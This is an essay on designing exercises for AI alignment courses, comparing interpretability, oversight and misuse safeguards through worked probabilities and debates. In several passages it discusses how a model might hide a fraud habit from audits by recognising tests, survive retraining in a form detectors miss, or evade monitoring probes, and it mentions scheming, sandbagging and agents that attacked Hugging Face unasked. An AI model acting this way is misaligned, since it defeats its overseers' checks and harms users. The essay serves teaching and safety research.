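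Finally, retraining can go wrong. If the developer trains the model until the tool no longer detects the habit, the model may keep the habit in a form that the tool misses. Google DeepMind's team, which is excited about using a model's internals to guide training, accepts that all such methods break under enough training pressure. I expect few newcomers to think of this unaided, so a facilitator may have to raise it.

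### What the numbers are good for

The weakest link in the table is the decision link, at 0.5. Raising it to 0.7 lifts the total from 0.15 to about 0.21, while making the output link perfect lifts it only to about 0.17. This gives an interpretability researcher a reason to work on evidence that would persuade a sceptical executive rather than on a more detailed tool. Google DeepMind's team similarly argues that stakeholders would need strong and rigorous evidence for serious action against a scheming model. The company could also strengthen this link by agreeing in advance which findings would delay a release.

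To choose which link to work on, the participant has to ask how much an extra year of work could raise each figure, since some links have low figures because nobody knows how to strengthen them. A researcher with no influence over the company may do better working on detection.

A single chain can also understate an agenda's value. Suppose the developer gives the model to a few customers on trial, and the model falsifies a minor entry. Investigators use interpretability to show that it did so deliberately, and the company withdraws it before the general release. If this second route has a 0.10 chance of working and is independent of the first, both fail with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, so the total chance of preventing the fraud rises to about 0.24. The routes are not independent, because both need a working tool and a company willing to act on it. But the assumption makes little difference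 here, since the total must lie between 0.15, if the second route works only when the first does, and 0.25, if they never work together. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda treats interpretability as one valuable part of a portfolio of safeguards. Someone who assesses only its most famous use will miss part of its value.

The product can also overstate an agenda's impact. The 0.15 applies only if the model has the habit. If 2 models in 100 would have it, the check prevents fraud in about 0.3 cases per 100 releases. Participants also need to subtract any benefit that would have occurred without the agenda. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, argues that other methods would probably achieve interpretability's goals better. If ordinary tests would have caught a third of the cases that the tool catches, the tool adds only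 about 0.10. Google DeepMind's team tries to meet this objection by looking for problems where standard techniques fail, such as when a model recognises that it is being tested.

Such numbers are most useful when two people compare them. If one participant gives detection 0.7, another gives it 0.2, and they agree on everything else, they should discuss detection. Without the numbers, they might have had a vaguer argument about whether interpretability is "promising".

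Participants can go badly wrong if they take the product of their estimates seriously. Someone who gives every step a probability of 0.8 gets 0.33 with five steps and 0.11 with ten, so an agenda can look three times worse merely because its critic divided it into more steps. People also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps succeeded. A company that has already paid for the tool and given its auditors time to investigate is probably more likely than an average company to act on a warning, so participants should give that step a higher probability. I would therefore have participants give a range for each step and never let them rank two agendas by comparing products.

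A professional safety argument may not need every step to hold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from numbered claims with likelihoods stated in words. One claim is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Four separate lines of support come from earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the actual training process and an alignment assessment. None of the four supports more than "unlikely" by itself, but each added line strengthens the conclusion because it is an alternative reason for the same claim. Participants should check whether an argument needs all its steps to hold before they multiply probabilities.

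For some valuable research, nobody could write down the chain in advance. A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues suggests, to be deliberately provocative, that this is true of the most important breakthroughs, and imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. This is a fair objection to using the procedure as a test that every project must pass. Google DeepMind's team allows exploratory work that serves several purposes, provided there is at least one "somewhat plausible story" for how it helps. That standard seems reasonable for an exercise too. Participants can write "I don't know who would use this", as long as they don't then claim that the work will prevent a catastrophe.

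### BlueDot's "Evaluate an approach"

BlueDot Impact built a simpler version of this exercise into its March 2024 alignment course. Before the session on scalable oversight, each participant chose one approach to research. By the end of the paired work, the partner had to be able to explain from memory:

- what the approach is
- how it helps human feedback align AI systems more effectively
- why it might not work
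- how well it helps with alignment in the best case

The last question is the best of the four because newcomers often object that a method might fail, but less often ask whether its success would matter much. For example, someone who has researched AI debate could decide that the method would work well for factual questions but wouldn't settle what a model does when nobody holds a debate.

The four questions don't cover who would use the approach or why a company would pay for it. A fifth question, "Who would have to adopt this, and what would it cost them?", would fill the gap. Participants can also take much of their answers to the first two questions from the course, because BlueDot Impact wrote its own introduction to the approaches in that session.

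In the session, each participant pairs up with someone who studied a different approach. One teaches their approach for seven minutes without looking at notes, while the other asks questions. They then swap roles for another seven minutes. The whole group then meets for 20 minutes, and the facilitator picks two to four people to explain the approach they just learned. The person who taught it says whether the summary is accurate, and the group briefly discusses the approach.

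BlueDot Impact's *Teach-swap-explain* gives the organisers' reasons for the format. Teachers discover what they don't understand when a partner questions them, and learners listen more actively because they may have to repeat the explanation. Everyone speaks for a similar amount of time, and participants prepare better when they know someone will quiz them. These are plausible reasons to expect people to learn the material, but the check at the end covers only accuracy. If the teacher gives a poor objection to the debate agenda and the learner repeats it accurately, both pass. A facilitator could fix this by asking each learner to add a sentence on which of the teacher's objections is weakest and why.

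*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants consistently named these activities among their favourites, enjoyed digging into a topic and felt obliged to do the exercise properly. The rare complaints were that some of the extra readings were quite technical and that the activity went badly when others had not prepared. BlueDot Impact heard much the same in interviews about its June 2024 course, though it reached nobody who had dropped out. One person disliked the activity because partners had sometimes researched their case only lightly or had chosen the same one. A sign-up sheet with one name per approach would prevent duplicates. Poor preparation is harder to fix, and a facilitator may need a spare approach ready to teach.

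*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that a couple of participants found the session structures repetitive. Jones kept the structures because he thought they taught concepts very well, though he considered the discussions a less direct way to develop critical thinking.

In the March review, Jones reports that group discussions went better when facilitators asked "how could you improve" a proposal than when they asked why it might be insufficient or whether it would be useful. This is the review's most useful finding for designers, but it is his impression from running the course, so it deserves about as much weight as an experienced teacher's hunch.

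A participant can answer a request for criticism with "debate might not scale" without knowing which part of debate would stop working, but anyone who tries to improve debate has to find that part. In the first half of the same BlueDot session, participants had four minutes to think of ways to extend debate, such as letting the judge ask questions. They then discussed in pairs which ideas would help most, how to test them and when they would fail.

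The drawback is that participants may assume every proposal deserves another repair. Some agendas aren't worth pursuing, and participants should be free to say so. A facilitator can add "or explain why no repair would be worth the effort" to the prompt.

### Building a plan and breaking it

The AGI-risk exercise that rules out appeals to authority is a *builder-breaker exercise*. Participants find a specific flaw in their plan, repair the plan, and look for the next flaw. If they can't find a repair, they start again with a new plan. The exercise's example is an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The plan's flaw is that even a safe oracle would not stop a rival company from building an AI that does act, perhaps six months later. The suggested repair is to have the oracle predict which research would be catastrophic and how to persuade the rival to stop.

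Suppose that in the release check, auditors give the finished model 10,000 test tasks, read its internal activity with the tool, and report any sign that the model intends to falsify accounts.

Students can look for a weak link in this plan by considering what the model computes during the tests. The model might falsify accounts only when it expects no audit, and recognise all 10,000 tasks as tests. It may then never work out how to falsify anything, in which case its activity contains no such plan for the tool to describe. The auditors would correctly see a model keeping honest accounts during the tests. This is a better flaw to propose than "the model might deceive the tool", because it identifies when the check fails and explains why a more accurate tool would not help.

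The repair is to run part of the check during real work. For four weeks before release, the developer's staff use the model to do their accounts, and the tool reads its activity throughout. This gives the model genuine opportunities to commit fraud, so staff keep a separate record to limit the damage from any fraud.

For the second round, suppose the staff give the model a million small tasks and the tool raises a false alarm on one in a thousand, or 1,000 in total. If each takes two hours to investigate, the auditors need 2,000 hours, but a team of five has only 800 hours in four weeks. They will be tempted to make the tool less sensitive, which may remove the real alarm along with most of the false ones.

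Google DeepMind's team describes an arrangement that could serve as the next repair. *Probes*, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and need very little compute, monitor everything. An AI investigator examines whatever they flag, perhaps by changing details of the situation to see what drove the behaviour. This takes more resources than probing, but it happens rarely and still takes fewer than a human investigation. The auditors then read only the cases that remain suspicious. In a third round, the breaker might ask which model serves as the investigator and whether it could have learned the same habit.

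Participants can now reconsider the figures in the chain. Moving the check into real work should raise the detection figure, but it also slows the check, which may lower the figure for use. The less demanding investigation may offset some of that drop. If a repair changes none of the figures, the breaker should ask which weakness it fixed.

A commenter on the exercise suggests that people who can't find a flaw imagine how an ordinary human would defeat the plan. For example, a dishonest bookkeeper who knew about the four-week trial would wait until week five. This is easier than thinking about a superintelligence's abilities, and less likely to lead to vague answers.

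### Whether imagined flaws can replace feedback

The exercise's author argues that scientists learn which ideas are promising by often being proved wrong in experiments. AGI safety researchers lack much of that feedback because AGI does not exist yet, and the author knows of no better approximation than repeatedly building and breaking plans. After enough rounds, participants see the same kinds of flaw recur and begin to recognize which parts of the problem are hard.

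One objection is that imagining a flaw in a plan doesn't test it. A failed experiment gives a researcher outside evidence that they were wrong, but in this exercise the same person may propose the plan, find the flaw and judge whether it is real. If that person misunderstands how models represent their own plans, they will repeat the mistake in every round. A partner helps, but less so if both learned the subject from the same readings. Flaws that keep coming up might therefore be the hard parts of the problem, or only the worries that the course emphasised.

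Given this objection, I don't think the exercise replaces feedback, but it is still a good way to find out what needs testing. Pfau describes a professional version, in which his team tries to turn each assumption behind a safety case into a precise theoretical statement or a clean evaluation.

The flaws in the release check can be tested this way. For the first, researchers could train a model to show a habit only when its input shows no sign of an audit, then see whether the tool finds any trace of the habit during recognisable tests. For the second, the developer could run an existing monitor on old records and count the false alarms. Participants can't run either test in a two-hour session, but they can write down the test and the result that would make them abandon their claim that the flaw exists. Researchers can get far more feedback from today's models than they could when they had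 only future systems to reason about, so a course has little excuse for leaving this step out.

With more time, participants can test their plans outside the classroom. In BlueDot Impact's self-paced project, *Personal Theory of Impact*, they spend at least 20 hours over two weeks writing a one- to two-page brief on what they would do with six months of full-time work. They also keep a log of who they spoke to, what they built or tried, and what they learned. By talking to an auditor for half an hour, participants could discover a mistake about the use link that they would not find in ten rounds of builder-breaker.

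Some links will remain untested, especially those about models much more capable than today's. Participants will have to rely mainly on imagination to assess these links, so they should treat their conclusions as tentative.

### Common failures

The easiest mistake is to copy the agenda's own pitch. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all *jailbreaks*, the tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. A participant writes:

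> Interpretability lets us look inside models, so developers can systematically block all jailbreaks.

The participant has dropped Amodei's "might" and added nothing. A facilitator can ask what the developer would do when the tool exposes a jailbreak. The developer could retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and each option depends on different conditions to work. If the participant has no idea, she was repeating the original sentence as a slogan, even if Amodei could have defended it.

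Another participant leaves out adoption:

> Researchers build a tool that detects hidden goals, so companies stop releasing models that have them.

This theory of change omits the use and decision links, though it sounds complete. With the invented figures, omitting them raises the product from 0.15 to 0.50. Participants should also consider what a developer would have to give up to adopt a method, which they can do without having worked at an AI company. Google DeepMind's team expects that methods which use a model's internals during training would need significant success before developers adopted them, because they require large changes to ordinary training systems. These methods also have to work better than simply getting better data.

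The hardest failure to notice looks like careful thinking:

> Interpretability tools may not scale, they may produce false alarms, and companies may ignore them. Interpretability is still a promising way to check models before release.

Every caveat is reasonable, and the conclusion would be the same without them. The participant has probably learned that good answers contain limitations. A facilitator can pick one caveat and ask what she would do differently if it were true. She might then write:

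> The tool misses too much for a clean result to mean anything. I would let auditors use it to stop a release, but never to approve one, and spend next year's money on measuring how often it misses goals we planted.

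## Mapping threat models to agendas

In a mapping exercise, participants start with several harms and ask which agendas would prevent each one. This reverses the order of a theory of change, which starts with an agenda and explains how it would prevent a harm. Participants may find that an agenda with a convincing theory of change works mainly against a danger they consider unlikely.

The procedure has four parts:

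1. Write each threat as a sequence of steps, from the first thing that goes wrong to the harm.
2. Mark each step that an agenda would interrupt, and say how.
3. Estimate what share of the threat's risk the agenda would remove.
4. Give a reason for every estimate, including those near zero.

Participants tend to leave a cell blank instead of explaining a low estimate, so others have no stated claim to dispute, such as "interpretability does little about misuse".

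Researchers do a version of the exercise's first part in their own work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six risks step by step from an initial hazard to the resulting harm, in order to find interventions that suit each scenario.

### BlueDot's kill-chain exercise

In "Break the kill chain", an exercise in BlueDot Impact's technical course, participants break a threat into steps and then look for places to block it. The exercise follows 50 minutes on "Assuming harm" and an hour on "Building defences". Only people with an account can see its text, so this general description is based on the public outline and participants' write-ups.

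The method comes from security work. Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposes a single chain of attack steps for online abuses as varied as scams and election interference, because very different attackers may follow the same steps. Blocking any one step disrupts at least part of an operation, and blocking many can disrupt it thoroughly. An agenda can therefore earn partial credit for partly blocking a threat, and one defence may work against several threats.

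The collapse of critical infrastructure is well suited to this approach. BlueDot Impact's course reading *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* (Ang, 2025) explains that an attacker has to gain access, develop an attack, plant it, evade detection and carry it out. Ang expects AI to automate the two most expensive stages, reconnaissance and weaponisation (turning a software flaw into a working attack).

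Misuse safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, would interrupt the chain at those two stages. They would not stop an attacker who has downloaded a model and removed its filters. Suppose 60 per cent of attackers use a guarded model and safeguards stop half of them. The safeguards then remove 30 per cent of the risk (0.6 × 0.5), provided the attackers they stop don't switch to an unguarded model. If a participant writes this down, a facilitator can question both estimates and the assumption about switching.

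The reading already lists the steps and points to the two where AI matters most, so a participant could hand in an excellent chain for infrastructure collapse without having built any of it. The course also suggests where the agendas belong, but inconsistently. BlueDot Impact's five layers put interpretability under detection, while the outline in its *Unit 4*, from the AGI Strategy course, lists an introduction to interpretability under "Constrain dangerous AI capabilities". A participant who answers "detect" or "constrain" still has to say which step of which threat the research would interrupt.

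*Misalignment by Reaction* shows how a group can drift towards the supplied material. It reports that each participant in the course's fifth unit brought a catastrophic scenario for the group to analyse in terms of capabilities, alignment, control and governance. The participant who wrote it had devised a new scenario, in which clumsy rules block all of an AI agent's rewards, including those for good behaviour, and the agent learns to work around the rules to get a stable reward back. His remedy was to let such an agent go dormant. Somebody objected that the overseers would first have to notice that the agent was in trouble, and the scenario assumes that their rules are too coarse for that. He accepted the point and revised his remedy.

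That exchange was evaluation, and it concerned a threat that wasn't in any of the readings. But the group chose infrastructure collapse for its joint analysis, and he based his action plan on it. He describes it as the most "operationally well-bounded" of the four scenarios in the readings, which is a good reason to choose it for a short exercise but not to think it the most important. This is one person's account of one group, but a facilitator could still guard against a similar drift toward the assigned scenarios by reserving half the time for a threat that isn't in the readings.

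Kill-chain analysis can also cover dangers that have no attacker or final blow. A graduate of BlueDot Impact's 2025 course reports writing a full analysis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many decisions to delegate work to AI, each of them sensible at the time. To block a step in this chain, participants have to look for something that would change many of those decisions at once, such as an easy way for people to check the AI's work. A safeguard that stops one hospital from handing its staffing decisions to an AI system leaves other organisations free to hand over theirs.

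Even an attack may have no convenient step to block. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, which would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. It covers two routes to such a blackout and finds no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The tightest constraint appears to be operational. A participant who circles one step and writes "block here" may therefore be doing so because the exercise's format calls for it, rather than because the threat has such a step.

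Muller (2024) criticises the kill chain more broadly in *Cybersecurity in practice*, arguing that it shapes how security professionals construct threats as well as how they respond to them. In an alignment course, it would probably lead participants to favour threats that divide neatly into steps. A facilitator can test for this by asking which danger was hardest to write as a chain, and whether anyone gave it less weight for that reason.

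### A matrix with three threats

Once participants have a chain for each threat, they can put their estimates in a table. This example uses invented numbers and covers three threats: a model concealing a goal that its developers did not intend, people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe (misuse), and a gradual loss of human influence. A participant gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are her estimates of each threat's share of the total risk. Each cell is the share of that threat's risk that an agenda would remove if it went about as well as she expects.

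| | Hidden goals (0.5) | Misuse (0.3) | Gradual loss of influence (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.125** |
| Misuse safeguards | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | **0.104** |
| Scalable oversight | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.110** |

An agenda's score is the weighted sum of its row. Interpretability scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.125, so on these figures the agenda would remove an eighth of the total risk.

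The participant also has to defend nine cells. Her reasons might be:

| | Hidden goals | Misuse | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Auditors find some hidden goals before release | Detectors inside the model catch a few requests that text filters miss | Investigators can sometimes show that a model is steering its users |
| Misuse safeguards | Filters stop a few harmful actions, whatever the motive | They stop half of the attackers who use guarded models | Filters have no reason to block a useful service |
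| Scalable oversight | Training rewards deception less often when people can check the work | Raters recognise more requests whose harm is not obvious | People who can still check the work are better able to take it back |

These reasons are short enough for students to write down in a session, which lets a partner notice the weak ones. For example, "Raters recognise more requests" might be worth 0.05 or nothing.

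Interpretability's 0.20 for hidden goals affects the result more than any other cell because it has the largest weight. It lies between the two totals from the worked theory of change, about 0.15 for the release check alone and 0.24 with the customer trial. If the participant counts only the release check and enters 0.15, interpretability's score falls to 0.100 and it drops from first place to last. The ranking is too fragile to base a career choice on, so the table is more useful for finding out what the ranking depends on.

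### Where the ranking switches

Suppose the participant becomes more worried about misuse and less worried about hidden goals. Let *m* be the weight on misuse. Gradual loss of influence keeps its 0.2, so hidden goals get 0.8 − *m*. The two scores are then:

- interpretability: 0.20(0.8 − *m*) + 0.05*m* + 0.01 = 0.17 − 0.15*m*
- misuse safeguards: 0.02(0.8 − *m*) + 0.30*m* + 0.004 = 0.02 + 0.28*m*

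They are equal when 0.15 = 0.43*m*, which gives *m* ≈ 0.35. Above that value, safeguards rank first. The participant started at 0.30, so moving only 0.05 of the total weight reverses her conclusion. If the extra weight comes from gradual loss of influence instead, the ranking switches at *m* = 0.375.

Scalable oversight does not rank first at any value of *m* in this example. Safeguards overtake it at an *m* of about 0.32, and it overtakes interpretability only at 0.60, when both are well behind the leader.

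The exercise should expose this threshold as the crux. Two participants who agree on every cell but put misuse at 0.30 and 0.40 will recommend different agendas, so they should discuss whether misuse makes up more than about a third of the risk. Participants who put misuse at 0.10 and 0.25 disagree by more, but both would choose interpretability, so they can leave that disagreement for later.

Participants may find it helpful to ask what evidence would move someone across the threshold. In October 2025, Ang wrote that models could not yet carry out a full cyber operation, from reconnaissance to attack, by themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. One participant might put more weight on misuse as a result, since an attacker could use the same skills. Another might put more weight on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, since nobody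 had asked the agents to attack that company. Both readings are reasonable, and *m* may hardly change for a participant who adopts both.

Altering a weight is also a quick way for a facilitator to find out whether a participant's recommendation depends on her reasons.

### What the scores leave out

Misuse and misalignment overlap. In *A Playbook for Securing AI*, one governance student who had learned from the course to separate the two found the division "somewhat artificial", because a capable system could look the same from outside in either case. For example, an employee who secretly trains a model to serve him is misusing it, but he has also created a model with a hidden goal.

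Suppose such sabotage accounts for 0.1 of the total risk, and the participant moves it from hidden goals to misuse. Misuse rises to 0.4, and if she leaves the cells alone, safeguards now appear to beat interpretability by 0.132 to 0.110. But she has only relabelled a danger, and auditors are as likely to find a planted goal as before. Interpretability's cell for misuse should therefore rise from 0.05 to 0.0875, the risk-weighted average of the column's old and new contents, and the cell for safeguards should fall from 0.30 to 0.23. With those corrections, interpretability's score returns to 0.125 and safeguards' to 0.104. Participants should re-estimate a column whenever they change what it contains, because otherwise relabelling a danger can change which agenda appears to win.

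Using a course's list of topics as threat models can lead to double counting. In spring 2026, the threat-models week at MAIA covered instrumental convergence, power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment. Instrumental convergence is the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and power. It is a reason to expect power-seeking, not a separate catastrophe, so a participant who gave each topic its own column would count one danger twice.

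Some agendas are worth little except in combination. Suppose interpretability can reveal a hidden goal, but retraining only buries the goal deeper unless overseers can tell honest work from a good imitation. Interpretability and oversight might then each remove 0.02 of the threat alone, but 0.30 together. Both would look hopeless in separate rows, while a joint row would score 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 from hidden goals alone, more than any total in the matrix. Participants can add a row for any pair they think belongs together, as long as they explain what each agenda contributes.

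The scores also leave out cost and crowding, so they don't show how much the next researcher would add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people work on interpretability and 50 on scalable oversight, and that each doubling of staff adds a benefit in proportion to the agenda's score. The value of the next researcher is then roughly proportional to the score divided by the staff, which is 0.000625 for interpretability and 0.0022 for oversight. The next researcher would therefore add about three and a half times as much to oversight, even though its score is lower. Progress may not follow that rule, but a participant who ignores crowding is also making an assumption, that it has no effect.

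A cell in the matrix can also be negative, which newcomers seldom consider. A speaker in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* warns that work on alignment, robustness and scalable oversight can end up increasing capabilities and creating new risks. Interpretability methods and demonstrations of failure might help bad actors improve their systems. Better oversight could make AI so dependable that organisations hand over decisions faster. If that changed the oversight agenda's cell for gradual loss of influence from 0.10 to −0.10, the agenda's score would fall from 0.110 to 0.070.

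### How the list of threats changes the result

Participants usually take their columns from an existing taxonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has six categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. The textbook for AISES, a course on AI safety, ethics and society, has four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

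Risks in the six-risk list are mostly grouped by what happens, while those in the textbook are grouped by who or what is responsible. An engineered pandemic therefore belongs under weapons in the list, but in the textbook it could fall under malicious use or accidents at careless organisations, depending on the cause.

A beginner with no view about the weights may treat every item as equally likely. The table below does this, using the figures from the worked matrix. Weapons, cyber offence and malicious use get the figures for misuse. Sudden loss of control and rogue AIs get the figures for hidden goals, and gradual loss of control gets the figures for gradual loss of influence. The four remaining risks get zero for every agenda.

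| | Score with six risks | Score with four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 0.107 | 0.080 |
| Interpretability | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Scalable oversight | 0.058 | 0.050 |

Scalable oversight ranks joint second with the six-risk list but last with the textbook's four headings, even though the research is the same. It drops because only the six-risk list has a separate entry for gradual loss of control, the risk where oversight does best relative to interpretability. Safeguards came last in the worked matrix, where hidden goals made up half of the total risk. They come first with both lists because equal weights reduce that share to a sixth with the six-risk list and a quarter with the textbook's headings.

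The zeros are debatable. Interpretability arguably deserves a score above zero for organisational risks, because a check before release might save a careless developer from its own mistakes. Any score above 0.07 would put it ahead of safeguards on the textbook's list. Whether it deserves that score is a better question for participants than which taxonomy is correct.

Courses revise their lists too. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, from an older version of AGI Strategy, has participants map the threats, spend 35 minutes on "Prioritising threat pathways", and choose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and critical infrastructure collapse. None of these is a model with a hidden goal, though the readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* address that danger with a piece called "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". A participant who built a matrix from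 the four options would therefore have no column for hidden goals, the threat on which interpretability scores best. In the newer outline, BlueDot Impact has replaced the options with loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and interpretability would score much better on that list.

A designer can't supply a complete list, but the prompt can make participants look beyond it:

> Before you fill in any cells, add a threat that the readings do not discuss, or split one that they treat as a single danger. Give the new threat a weight and reduce the other weights by the same total. Once you have filled in the cells, does the new threat change which agenda scores highest? If you cannot think of a threat to add, say which people or institutions you considered.

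### Model-evidence link diagrams

The closest method that researchers have tested in classrooms comes from Earth science. In a model-evidence link diagram, students see several pieces of evidence and two competing explanations of a phenomenon. They draw an arrow from each piece of evidence to each explanation to show whether the evidence supports, strongly supports, contradicts or has no bearing on the explanation. In the example from SERC's *Model-Evidence Link Diagrams* (2026), a webinar for teachers, one explanation is that people are changing the climate by releasing gases, and the other is that the Sun is giving off more energy.

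Like the threat-agenda matrix, the model-evidence link diagram requires students to fill in every connection and then justify some of them in writing. *Assessing students' evaluations on the model-evidence link diagram* (Bickel and Lombardi, 2015) sorts the written reasons into four levels: erroneous, descriptive, relational and critical.

Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum (2013) used the climate diagram with grade 7 students, aged about 12 or 13. They theorized that people quickly judge what is plausible and have to reconsider those judgments explicitly before they can rebuild their knowledge. The students shifted towards the scientific explanation, learned more about the climate, and still had these gains six months later. Other students at the same school, with the same teachers, constructed their own explanations from evidence and did not shift.

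In that comparison, the students with the diagram may have learned the correct explanation simply by reading it, since it was printed in front of them. The other students had to produce an explanation themselves.

In *Scaffolding scientific thinking*, Lombardi, Bailey and colleagues (2018) gave high-school students materials on four topics: climate change, fracking and earthquakes, wetlands, and the origin of the Moon. Some students compared two explanations using the usual diagram, some recorded the same links in a table with letter codes, and others used a diagram with only the scientific explanation. Plausibility and knowledge scores rose among students who compared two explanations but did not change among those who saw only one. Students who saw only one had also read the correct explanation, so reading it can't be the whole reason for the gains.

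The overall change was medium-sized, accounting for about 16 per cent of the variance in scores, and the test behind that figure implies usable results from only 60 to 70 students. This was a quasi-experiment: the researchers did not assign students to tasks purely at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They used a statistical model to relate better evaluation to later plausibility and knowledge, but conclude only that evaluation *may* influence them. *High School Students’ Evaluations, Plausibility (Re) Appraisals, and Knowledge*, an earlier study of the same four topics, reports similar shifts after students used the diagrams. It supports the overall pattern, but it didn't include the one-explanation version that makes the later experiment informative.

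For an alignment course, the most useful result is that the single explanation failed. Participants may gain less understanding from linking evidence to one agenda than from judging whether the same evidence counts for or against each of two. The letter-coded table succeeded, which suggests that a designer doesn't need the arrows.

The analogy is weaker for judging success. Earth scientists have an accepted explanation of current climate change, and the researchers counted movement towards it as improvement. Alignment researchers have no accepted ranking of agendas, so a shift towards interpretability could reflect good evaluation or merely the instructor's preference. Lombardi and colleagues note that loyalty to a social group can override a change in what someone finds plausible. That could matter in a course whose participants hope to be hired by people who favour one agenda.

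The evidence differs too. Students can link a record of solar energy directly to a claim about the Sun because both concern the same planet over the same years. An experiment on a 2026 model supports a claim about a 2030 model only if the two models are alike in the relevant way. Some of the diagrams do involve forecasting. In *Students’ Plausibility Shifts & Knowledge Gains When Evaluating Competing Models*, 76 participants worked with competing models of how much fresh water will be available in the future. But hydrologists can test a forecasting method on past decades, whereas nobody has a record of systems more capable than any yet built.

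Designers can adapt the diagram by making participants write down the assumption behind each link. The competing claims might be:

> A. Interpretability tools will usually reveal a hidden goal before release.
>
> B. A model that can hide a goal from testers can usually hide it from the tools too.

One piece of evidence is the auditors' finding that Claude Opus 4.6 can be aware of being tested without saying so. A participant might draw a supporting link to A and write "assumes that a hidden goal shows up in a model's activity as clearly as a belief about testing". Her partner might doubt that assumption, because a goal can stay inactive throughout a test, unlike a belief about the test. Researchers could start to investigate the assumption on today's models.

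Participants could also choose the evidence themselves. Schoute, Bailey and Lombardi (2024), in *Learning about science topics of social relevance*, compared scaffolds that give students less and more autonomy. In one newer form of the diagram, students pick four pieces of evidence from eight and two explanations from three. An alignment version could offer eight findings, including some that favour neither claim, and ask participants to explain one they left out. They would still choose from a supplied set, but having to reject half of it would stop them from treating every finding as equally important.

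## Arguing for one agenda over another

Someone who compares agendas alone can leave a weak estimate unexamined, whereas in an argument an opponent has a reason to attack it. Organisers can start an argument by having a group vote and explain the votes, assigning people sides to defend, making them swap sides halfway, or letting them spend an imaginary budget. These formats differ mainly in how much participants have to know about the agenda they like less.

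### Votes, and groups that agree

BlueDot's exercise, a gut-feeling vote followed by discussion in pairs, demands the least of participants. They need no preparation, only a partner who voted the other way.

Jones reports that participants in BlueDot's lead cohorts in 2024 probably agreed too much, so the organisers tried different statements over the week. He concluded that voting activities need more controversial statements. Kohn, writing about classrooms in general in *Cooperative Conflict*, thinks an absence of conflict may mean that students aren't interested, and that voting alone doesn't require anyone to listen or reflect.

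Controversy is easy to produce for bad reasons, though. "Interpretability is overrated" would split most groups because each person has a different idea of how highly other people rate it, and the pairs would spend their ten minutes finding that out. Asking for a number avoids this:

> Ten researchers will start work next month. How many should work on mechanistic interpretability, and how many on scalable oversight?

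Eight people who agree that interpretability matters might assign it 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 researchers. If the facilitator pairs the lowest with the highest and works inwards, one pair differs by six researchers and another by only one. If she pairs the lower four with the upper four in order (3 with 7, 5 with 7, 5 with 8, 6 with 9), every pair differs by at least two and has something to discuss.

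### Voting on what to fund

*Session 2* (2025) is the plan for a reading group's two-hour meeting on scheming, when an AI deliberately hides its misalignment to achieve its goals. Small groups choose from four readings, read for 20 minutes, and prepare a short talk on the main claims, one weakness and three questions. After the talks, everyone has 10 minutes to vote on which paper they would fund for follow-up work and explain why.

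Two of the readings mainly show that models can scheme and can deliberately underperform on tests. The other two are about detecting or reducing deception. The vote is therefore close to a choice between an agenda that demonstrates problems and one that builds remedies. An earlier question in the same plan, whether detecting scheming matters more than designing AIs that don't scheme, is even closer to such a choice.

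Choosing one paper forces a trade-off that a yes-or-no vote avoids. But each voter has read one paper and heard the others described for a few minutes, so she will probably favour her own. "Follow-up work" is also ambiguous, because a convincing paper may need less of it than a shaky paper on an important question. And the planned steps fill the whole two hours, so a late start would come out of the vote. An organiser could deal with the first two problems by changing the prompt:

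> You may not fund the paper you presented. What would the follow-up work test, and which result would make you regret the grant?

### Princeton's paper debates

Students in Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment, earned 35 per cent of their grade by debating research papers. Each student signed up for two debates over the term. From the second week, the class held two panels a week, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes, with these roles:

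- one presenter, who had up to eight minutes to explain the paper and its place in the field
- two proponents, who acted as reviewers in favour of accepting it
- two critics, who looked for limitations and for claims that the experiments did not support

The proponents then answered the critics, the panel argued over several rounds, and the rest of the class joined in.

The most useful rule required critics who found the experiments unconvincing to say which experiments were missing. Proponents could reply by pointing to the section that addressed the objection or by designing an experiment that would settle it. These tasks depend on the details of one paper, so a general argument remembered from a summary is little help.

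Audience members scored each paper before and after the debate, choosing from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 as if they were reviewing for a conference. The scale has no middle value, so everyone had to lean one way. The instructors then shared the audience's score from before and after. If that score is an average, it can hide changes of opinion. For example, if five people go from 5 to 8 and five go from 8 to 5, the average stays at 6.5. An instructor should therefore also report how many people moved in each direction.

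These debates were about individual papers rather than agendas, and a good paper can belong to an agenda that needs no more people. The course covered scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability in consecutive weeks, and a panel could discuss two papers. Another course could therefore give a panel one paper from each agenda and have it argue about which of the two the next grant should fund.

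### Assigned positions

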